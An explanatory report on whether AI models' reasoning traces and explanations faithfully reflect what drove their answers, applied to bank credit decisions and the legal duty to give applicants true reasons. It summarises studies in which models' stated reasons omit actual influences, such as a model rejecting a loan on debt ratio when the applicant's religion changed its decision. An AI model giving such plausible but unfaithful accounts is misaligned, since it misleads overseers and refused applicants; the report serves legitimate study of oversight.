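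Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a finer version on 16 frontier models and up to six tasks, with between 133 and 500 examples in most of the tests. They asked each model to think step by step, then removed one sentence at a time from its response and asked for the answer again. They also tried each sentence alone:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{steps whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all steps}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{steps that alone give the same answer}}{\text{all steps}}$$

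$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing either one of two of the bakery's five lines would change the recommendation, and one line alone would produce it, the score is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32.

For most of the models, removing a sentence of reasoning almost never changed the answer. The answer changed 0.1% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, and 1.7% of the time when Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 486 medical questions. For two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on school mathematics, it changed more than 90% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write "decorative" reasoning, which their answers don't depend on, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the best predictor of whether a model uses its reasoning.

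They also compared each model's accuracy with and without written reasoning, which shows whether it needs a trace at all:

| | Removing one step often changes the answer | Removing one step rarely changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps greatly improves accuracy | "Genuine" reasoning, 7 cases | "Scaffolding", 6 cases |
| Writing out steps makes little difference | No cases | "Decorative" reasoning, 9 cases |

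The scaffolding group is the hardest for a bank to deal with. On mathematics, Kimi-K2.5 was 94 percentage points more accurate with written steps than without, but removing any single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

A few of these numbers look wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini has the highest score, partly because a single sentence led it to the same verdict on a review only 1.6% of the time. The prompt still contained the review, and even a model guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time, so many of the reruns probably returned no usable answer. Fixing the software that extracts the answers had already changed Claude Opus's necessity score on classifying news articles from 73% to 3.5%. A validator running this kind of test should read a sample of the raw outputs before trusting the score.

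Low necessity also doesn't prove that a step is false. Without line 3 of the bakery's trace, the model can still find the policy in its instructions and the ratio in line 2. Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain a rate of 0.1%, since that would take about 1,000 separate lines of reasoning, each sufficient by itself. But a model that goes back to the original review needs only one, and deleting sentences from the trace leaves that review intact. Their result shows that the model did not need the text, but the text could still accurately describe what the model would conclude from the review.

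A finding of high necessity also needs a control, because a finely balanced answer may change after any disturbance. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included one in a study of models that look for security flaws in code. Suppressing a pattern inside the model that was associated with identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Suppressing random patterns changed it in between 5 and 11, so the effect specific to that pattern was much smaller than 15 cases.

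Barez and colleagues recommend causal checks that delete parts of the trace, but deletion can't reveal a factor that the trace leaves out, so these checks can't detect the influence of the address.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The most favourable recent evidence comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and the results of a bank's marketing. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two features. Five other language models saw the model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without.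 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The main results concern explanations written for users, some of them after the answer, but Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. This is good evidence that the text contains real information about the model, but it is less clear that the information comes from the model's knowledge of itself. When they swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. The Claude models' average, for instance, fell from 30.2%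 to 28.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in between 5% and 15% of cases. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

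### The same traces, three different rates

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of influential hints according to Chen and colleagues and 74.8% in Young's *Lie to Me*. The two studies worded their hints differently and may have used different versions of the model, but the method of judging also makes a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces that the search had missed raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, the search and panel together gave 94.8%.

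| What the hint says | Influenced cases | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

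The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the traces with a professor's opinion, which is hardly better than chance. Cohen's kappa shows this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated judges would reach if they said yes equally often:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The choice of judge also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the search and panel, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

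For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the search and panel found an acknowledgement where Claude Sonnet 4 did not in 883 traces, and the reverse happened in only two. In a common pattern, the model writes that a professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young regards both readings as defensible. A mention of the address is enough if a loan officer only wants a list of things the model noticed. The stricter reading is the right one for a bank that wants to cite the trace as the reason for a decision, because the model changed its answer when the hint appeared and the trace attributed the new answer to analysis.

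Rubrics also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses Gema and colleagues' test, instructs its judge to count a trace as not disclosing the cue whenever the judge is uncertain. This lowers the measured disclosure rate without any change in the model. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. When Gema and colleagues replaced their judge, every model's disclosure rate rose, but the main findings about tool results and inferred preferences stayed the same.

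A language model may also be bad at judging traces. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested one on traces that researchers had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For traces from the model Qwen3, the judge's average accuracy over the two labels ranged from 44% to 67% depending on the dataset, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's detector averaged about 75%, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which a bank can't get from most commercial vendors.

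A language model reviewing another model's work may miss errors even when it is given the right answer. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's conclusion and a reference answer, and asked whether each security analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, the jury was right 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, it recognised only 4 of the 34 that human reviewers had marked incorrect. A bank that plans to have one language model review another's loan traces should first test the reviewer on traces with known errors.

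### Are planted hints a fair test?

Defenders of traces reasonably object that hint tests are artificial, since loan files don't contain leaked answers. Mayne and colleagues add that the tests will stop working as models get harder to fool, because researchers can't score a hint that changes no answers. They quote Anthropic's admission when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". For now, researchers can still run these tests on open-weight models. Hints changed between 20% and 45% of the answers from each model Young tested.

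The tests aren't necessarily too harsh just because they are artificial. Cash flow is relevant to a credit assessment, so a model's traces probably mention it far more often than they mention planted hints. But validators worry about factors that don't belong in the assessment, such as the address or the owner's grammar. These are also less conspicuous than a planted hint, and Gema and colleagues found that models report less conspicuous cues less often.

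Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an omission may only make a trace incomplete, measured how much it helps to collect more traces. They sampled 128 for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a set of $k$ would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $n$ is the number of traces whose answer followed the hint and $c$ is the number of those that mention it. With a professor's opinion as the hint and sets of 16, the chance came close to 90% for one small model, Google's gemma-3-4b, but stayed below 50% for the other two. The 90% is also less impressive than it sounds. If only 10 traces in 100 mention the hint, a set of 16 still has an 84% chance of including one. A loan officer normally sees one trace per file, and would miss it nine times in ten.

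A stronger defence is that traces are more reliable when the model can't do the task without writing out its steps. Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra problems and DeepSeek-R1's results on mathematics support this. It is unclear whether lending is that kind of task. The five-line bakery example is likely to be fairly easy, since a current model can probably divide 96 by 80 without writing anything down. Lanham and colleagues found that traces mattered less on easier versions of the same addition problems.

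Models may need written steps more for weighing reasons against each other than for arithmetic. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 short reviews with a single clear signal and 100 with conflicting ones, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer 3% of the time with a single signal and 35% with conflicting signals. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 8% and 28%. The bakery's file, with its weak ratio and long record, resembles the mixed reviews. So the trace may matter more for borderline loans than for obvious ones, although even with conflicting signals, removing a single step left the answer unchanged about two thirds of the time or more.

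Even a trace that the model relies on can omit something that influenced the answer. If the bakery's address affects the recommendation by leading the model to write about the overdrafts in line 4, deleting that line would change the recommendation. The trace would then pass an intervention test even though it never mentions the address.

### What an omission rate tells a validator

Suppose a validator thinks there is a 10% chance that the address influenced a particular referral, and the trace doesn't mention the address. If traces mention an influential address 70% of the time, and never mention one that had no influence, the chance falls to about 3%. If they mention an influential address 35% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%, and if they mention it 2% of the time, the chance stays close to 10%.

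Reading more traces may not reveal the address's influence, because omissions don't seem to be independent from one trace to the next. Young's *Lie to Me* found that GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about its own earlier answer. Suppose the address had influenced 50 of 1,000 referrals. If each trace had its own 70% chance of mentioning the address, about 35 of those 50 would mention it. But a model that averages 70% might always mention seven out of ten factors and never mention the other three. All 50 traces could then leave out the address, and the validator would learn nothing about its influence from the other 950.

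For this reason, an average is the wrong measure for finding omitted factors. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average and may give too little assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. The score also varied from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so a bank can't assume that a good score on one task will carry over to loans. A bank also can't assume that a vendor who has trained a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness has improved it on others, because such gains may not transfer, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

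Good accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a trace depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it. They define unfaithfulness as

$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

where $D_2$ is the information a model draws from the supporting steps and $D_1$ is what it draws from the rest of the earlier text. On mathematics and multi-step questions, this share had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right. It did tend to be higher when the model was less certain of its answer. If lending works the same way, the traces most likely to mislead would be those for borderline firms, where loan officers have most reason to read them.

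A validator can measure how often traces disclose the address's influence by changing the address in a few hundred files and reading the traces wherever the recommendation changes. But the same test shows how often the address changes the recommendation, so she doesn't need the traces to learn that. A trace would be most useful to her if it warned her about a factor she hadn't thought of. Hint tests can't measure how likely she is to get such a warning, because someone has to think of each hint first.

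## Model explanations in credit decisions, and the duty to give true reasons

A US bank that turns down a loan application must give the applicant its actual reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements the Act. It applies whether or not bank supervisors have issued guidance on language models, and it sets a stricter test for a model's stated reasons than any supervisor does. Experiments on credit data provide little evidence that a language model's own account of its decision would meet that test.

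### What a lender owes an applicant it refuses

Lenders call the statement of reasons an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender must give the principal reasons, though the CFPB thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the CFPB's example of the age of a car.

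This is a demand for faithfulness, although Regulation B doesn't use the word. The bank might decline the bakery and write that its cash was too low for its loan payments. That reason is plausible because the ratio is below the bank's policy minimum. But if the bank declined because of the overdrafts and the ratio made no difference, the notice is false. The same principle applies to the sample forms in Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces. A lender can't tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't the one the lender used.

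The CFPB does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which is less than researchers ask for. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A trace could therefore misdescribe the model's steps and still supply a correct notice, as long as it named the right factors. But Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between an unfaithful trace and a merely incomplete one does not help a lender whose notice omits a principal reason, because the notice must include those reasons.

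The commentary requires that reasons from a credit scoring system relate only to the factors the system scored, and that reasons from a judgmental system relate to the factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A language model that reads a whole loan file fits neither description well, since it has no list of scored factors and isn't a person. The general rule about accuracy still applies, but the bank can't look up the reasons in a table of scored factors.

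The model only refers the bakery's file to a loan officer, which isn't a refusal. If the officer then reads the accounts, finds the ratio too low and declines, she can truthfully give that as the reason, even if the model referred the file because of the address. Her position is much weaker if she read only the model's five lines and agreed with them. The notice rules are looser for a business with revenue above $1 million, like the bakery. The bank may announce its decision orally and need only supply written reasons on request. The CFPB lets banks use the consumer rules for every business, and many will prefer a single process.

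### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB withdrew two circulars that covered algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Krieg DeVault quotes it, the agency had told lenders that they could not excuse a violation on the grounds that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". Circular 2023-03 dealt with the misuse of sample forms. The two were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

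The rule is unchanged, but lenders no longer have an explanation of how it applies to complex models. The official commentary requires the reasons they give to be accurate, and it makes no exception for models that are hard to understand.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes three changes: the agency removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of them changes the adverse action notice. In May the agency also stopped requiring lenders to collect some data on small-business loans, including the reasons for denials. A bank covered by that rule no longer has to report those reasons to the government, but it must still give them to the applicant.

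Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hurt one group more than others. For example, a model that favors polished letters might turn away more immigrant owners without using their place of birth. The CFPB now holds that ECOA doesn't cover such cases, for the first time in nearly 50 years according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But if writing style was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender still has to state it in the notice, which has become one of the few places under ECOA where such a preference would come to light.

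Courts may reverse the April changes. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over them on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center, which published that report, represents both plaintiffs. Theirs is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The amendments did not change the notice requirement, so the duty to give true reasons should survive either outcome.

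### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Checking a stated reason requires some other measure of what drove the decision. Banks commonly use SHAP for this. It starts from a baseline, the model's output for typical applicants, and divides the difference between that and one applicant's result among the inputs:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for this applicant, $\phi_0$ is the baseline, and $\phi_j$ is the share of input $j$ out of $M$ inputs.

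For example, a model might give typical firms a 70% chance of approval. Adding only the bakery's cash ratio lowers the chance to 50%, adding only its overdrafts lowers it to 60%, and adding both lowers it to 30%. The ratio lowers the chance by 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so SHAP assigns it the average, −25. The overdrafts lower the chance by 10 or 20 points, so SHAP assigns them −15. Together the two values account for the full drop, since 70 − 25 − 15 = 30.

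The number of orders to average grows from two with two inputs to about 5 × 10¹⁹ with 21, so software samples a few. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to language models by sampling four orders and using five typical borrowers to fill in the facts not yet revealed to the model. Even this took about 440 model runs per loan, so they analysed only 250 loans.

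The resulting shares are estimates, and a different sample of orders would change them somewhat. The fill-in values can also create borrowers who could not exist, such as one with a large loan and the monthly payment of a small one. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the comparison firms had all had the bakery's ratio, the ratio's share would have been zero. A mismatch between a model's explanation and its SHAP values is a good reason to investigate, but the error could be in either.

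Regulation B allows the same kind of disagreement. The CFPB accepts several methods for choosing which reasons to disclose from a scorecard. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the bakery gets 20 points for its ratio and 10 for its account history. If all applicants average 40 and 24, the ratio has the larger shortfall, by 20 points to 14. If those who barely passed average 26 and 22, the account history has the larger shortfall, by 12 to 6. Either ranking is acceptable, because both come from points that the scorecard awarded.

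### Stated effects and measured effects

AlMarri and Marti's team gave three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) a set of loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. The models used 21 facts about each loan to estimate the chance that the borrower would repay. In a separate prompt, the researchers named one fact at a time and asked whether it would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

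All three models described the effect of a borrower's debt-to-income ratio as negative. But at high ratios, Gemma's SHAP values showed that more debt raised its estimate of repayment. For LendingClub's own risk grade, the stated and measured effects agreed for every model. The researchers examined only these two factors closely, so their results show that a sensible answer can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

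A second paper from largely the same team has the counts. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used four small models and three datasets: 7,027 Polish companies, of which 271 went bankrupt; 79,206 loan applications; and 23,001 licensed financial staff in Hong Kong, of whom 478 did not renew. They classed a feature's measured effect as positive or negative if its SHAP values rose or fell with the feature, and as neutral if the correlation was within 0.1 of zero. Then they counted how many of each model's stated effects matched. These are the results when they also asked for a short rationale:

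| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

The models matched 78 of 188, or 41%, where guessing among three options would give 33%. On loan repayment they matched 25 of 48, or 52%. All four models averaged lower without the rationale. AlMarri and Ravaut's team suspects that the models responded to the names of the features, because a word like "profit" or "cash" suggests an answer regardless of how the model uses the number. This is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' finding that an explanation of one model's behavior works nearly as well when a different model writes it.

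The result is less damning than it looks. The prompt asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", and a model could reasonably answer "positive" to mean that the feature was useful. Two of the models also ranked licence holders worse than chance, so they had little behaviour to explain. Neither paper tested a reasoning trace. The models answered a general question about each feature in a separate prompt, so the studies show that small models from 2024 are poor at describing their own general behaviour. A current model that writes out its reasoning about one borrower may do better.

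### Copying reasons and guessing them

A bank could also let a conventional model make the decision and use a language model only to explain it. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this approach in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features. For 500 test loans, they ranked the features by contribution to the prediction, using coefficients for the regression and SHAP for XGBoost.

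In the first version, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the ranking and had to return it. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, when Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". Geng and colleagues call this role a translator, but the prompt told the models to copy the list in a fixed format and forbade prose. The result shows that a language model can copy a list of reasons almost without error, but not whether it can turn the list into a letter without changing the meaning. The list also doesn't record whether each feature helped or hurt the borrower, which a letter of refusal would have to get right.

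In the second version, the models received the borrower's details and the predicted risk, but no ranking, and had to name the four features that mattered most. Picking four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right on average.

| | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
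| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Without examples, half of these scores are below chance. The models presumably named the factors a credit analyst would expect, while the regression gave more weight to others. Two worked examples helped, especially with the regression, whose weights are the same for every borrower. But GPT-4-turbo, the best of the three, named all four features correctly for only 13 of 500 loans with the regression and 3 of 500 with XGBoost.

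These models were guessing at the reasoning of a different system, so the figures apply directly to a loan officer who pastes a declined application into a chatbot and asks why the scorecard rejected it. The chatbot will give her four plausible reasons, most of which will probably be false. The figures don't measure how well a language model reports its own reasoning.

### Influences that the traces leave out

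The most direct evidence on loan approval comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They wanted to find influences that nobody had thought to test for, so they automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's tone.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. Another check discards pairs that differ in other ways.
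3. The model under test approves or rejects both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The program counts the pairs where the decision changed, and tests whether more of them changed in one direction than the other.
5. It reports the attribute if the difference is statistically significant and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the changed pairs.

They ran this on seven models with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Every model had at least one influence that its reasoning mostly left out:

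| Version the model favoured | Models | Rise in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Better English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| More formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
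| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |

In one pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion as a factor. A loan officer who saw only one of the responses would have had no reason to doubt it.

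For the bakery, the findings on English and tone are more worrying than the one on religion, because loan files rarely state a religion but this one contains a letter from the owner. Suppose 10,000 applicants write such letters and formal wording raises the approval rate by 4 points. The bank would then refuse about 400 more applicants if they all wrote informally than if they all wrote formally. Whether tone would be a "principal reason" for those refusals is a legal question outside the scope of the experiment. The ratio may also have counted against the same applicants. But a notice that gave only the ratio would be hard to defend if the same firm would have got its loan with a better-written letter.

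The evidence that these attributes influence decisions is stronger than the evidence about how often the reasoning conceals them. As in hint tests, some decisions change by chance. The statistical test, McNemar's, allows for this by comparing the number of changes in each direction, $b$ and $c$:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

If 220 pairs changed in favour of one religion and 130 the other way, the statistic would be 90² / 350, or about 23, which is far too large to be chance. But if the 130 changes were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves 90 that religion caused. If the reasoning cited religion in 42 of the 350 changed pairs, the measured rate would be 12%, close to the 12.4% that Arcuschin and colleagues report for the religion test. If all 42 were among the 90, the true rate would be 47%, which is still poor but much higher.

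Two other findings bear on whether better models will solve the problem. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a comparable model without reasoning training. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a remark as a mention, so Grok looks more transparent even when the attribute changed its decisions. A bank that copied the remark into its records might be falsely denying that the attribute affected the decision.

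As an audit, the method is also limited to attributes that the first language model proposes, and the rewritten applications sometimes change more than they should. To test it, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain attributes, and the method detected 85% of them. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair, and leave the user to decide which influences are legitimate. A lender might well decide that clear English in a business plan is a fair consideration, but it would then have to tell refused applicants that it had considered this.

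### Right answers from wrong calculations

A model can report its reasoning accurately and still have reasoned badly. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations on 205 invented problems in financial risk, such as whether a bank still has enough liquid assets after a downgrade. Thirty were long problems in which each result affects the next. Each configuration had one attempt per problem, and a single wrong or missing item failed the whole answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 88.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in AlMarri's studies, passed 6.3%.

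The individual errors are more useful to a validator than the scores. In one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated a borrower's chance of default as 13.39% in normal conditions and 23.62% under stress. The rule called for closer monitoring if the stressed figure exceeded 15%, but Gemini compared the normal figure with the limit instead and reported no breach. In another problem, GPT-6 Luna converted some collateral wrongly and understated how much the bank stood to lose, but reached the right decision to escalate the case.

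Outcome tests would catch Gemini's error but miss Luna's. They could also miss an error if the model overlooks the bakery's oven lease and calculates a ratio of 1.20 instead of 1.00. If the bank refers every file between 1.00 and 1.25, the referral is still correct, and a test that compares recommendations will count it as a success. The same mistake could produce a wrong recommendation for another firm with a lease. Reading the trace is worthwhile here because it shows the wrong payment figure, which anyone with the accounts can check.

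Yousefi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are. Some failures also had causes other than faulty reasoning. A few reference answers were disputable, and some models lost marks for omitting a field or using a different sign.

An adverse action notice offers an applicant little protection against this kind of mistake. If the model counted the lease twice, annual payments would come to $112,000 and the ratio would be 0.86, so the bank might decline the application. A notice that cited cash flow would name the correct factor, but the owner would not learn that the figure was wrong, because the bank doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her.

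### Who decides, and who writes the reasons

The bakery's bank could have a language model read the file, make the decision and give the reasons. Or it could use a scorecard to make the decision, software to identify which factors lowered the score the most, and a language model to put those factors into words.

If the language model makes the credit decision, the bank has to show that the factors in the trace are the ones that mattered. It could do this by rerunning declined files with changes, and take the reasons it gives in the notice from those reruns instead of from the trace. For a table of 21 facts, many lenders could afford AlMarri's 440 runs per loan. A real file is harder to test, because an owner's letter has no fixed list of features. Someone has to decide whether to vary its tone, length, grammar or mention of a sick relative, and the notice could still omit a factor that nobody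 varied.

If the scorecard makes the decision, the reasons exist before the language model writes anything. The software might find that the bakery lost the most points on its cash ratio and its account history, and pass those two reasons to the model. The bank can then check every letter against the list for small changes of meaning, like Claude's substitution of months for years, and for additions that seem helpful. A model might tell the owner that her firm is too young, which the scorecard never counted against her, or promise that another $4,000 of cash would get her the loan. Both mistakes are much easier to detect than an influence that an explanation leaves out, because the bank has a correct list to compare with the letter.

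A bank hardly needs a language model to write the notice, because the CFPB accepts a few words for each factor and the bank can store those in advance. A language model would be more useful for explaining the decision to staff or answering the owner's questions, as long as it works from the same list of factors.

The second design leaves out some information, because a scorecard can't use the owner's letter or a lease mentioned in the notes to the accounts. It is unclear how much accuracy a bank would lose as a result. On LendingClub's tables, LightGBM, a conventional model, ranked borrowers better than AlMarri's three language models, scoring 0.73 against 0.61 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. But the language models were small and had no training on the task, and the tables contained no letters. A strong current language model with complete files might beat the scorecard, and the bank would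 then have to weigh better decisions against reasons it could prove.

Combining a scorecard with a language model can bring the first problem back. Under the CFPB's commentary, if an applicant passes the scorecard and then fails a second review, the reasons given for the denial must come from the second review. A bank that lets a language model reject applicants who passed the scorecard therefore needs true reasons from the language model for every rejection.

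The case is subtler if the language model gives the scorecard judgements as well as figures copied from the accounts. A bank might ask it to read the owner's letter and rate "management quality" from 1 to 10, then use the rating in the scorecard. A refusal notice that cited management quality would name a factor the scorecard did score. But if the rating mostly reflected the owner's grammar, she would still not know why she had been refused.

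## Whether a bank can obtain, reproduce and keep the trace

So far, the bank in the bakery example has been able to see the model's raw reasoning. A bank that buys its model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google normally can't, because all three companies withhold the raw text and offer customers a summary on request. In that case, the five lines in the loan file are either that summary or an explanation the model wrote as part of its answer, and a validator needs to know which.

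### What the three main providers return

OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers pay for reasoning tokens and can see how many the model used. They receive a summary of the reasoning only if their software requests one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI.

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field by default and, on request, a summary written by a different model. Several current Claude models may also refuse a prompt that asks them to put their internal reasoning into the answer. A bank that wants reasons in the loan file should therefore ask the model for the grounds for its recommendation, with page numbers, and treat the result as an explanation written after the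 hidden reasoning.

Google treats Gemini similarly. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers get only the final output unless they turn summaries on, and even then a simple request may not produce one. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, which covers the company's platform for businesses, could easily mislead a validator. It opens with an offer to view the "full thinking process", but its detailed instructions are for viewing summaries.

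| Source of the model | Raw reasoning | By default | On request | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Withheld | No reasoning text | Summary | Yes, if the customer turns off storage at OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Withheld | Empty field on newer models | Summary by another model | Yes |
| Google | Withheld | Final output only | Summary, sometimes empty | Yes |
| Open-weight model run by the bank | Available | Full text | Not needed | Not needed |

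The encrypted copy lets the provider's servers reuse the model's earlier reasoning later in a conversation. The bank can store it but can't read it. It is also a poor long-term record, because OpenAI discards it when a customer moves to another model family, and copies from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions two reasons for providers to withhold the text of a trace. Other developers could use traces to train their own models, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Neither reason has much to do with lending, but banks get the same product as other customers.

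A summary is weaker evidence than a raw trace. Auditors trust originals more than conversions, and the summary is written by a second model that the bank has not validated. Anthropic states that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. But if the model wrote 3,000 words about the bakery and mentioned the address in one sentence, the summary will include the address only if the second model treats it as a key idea.

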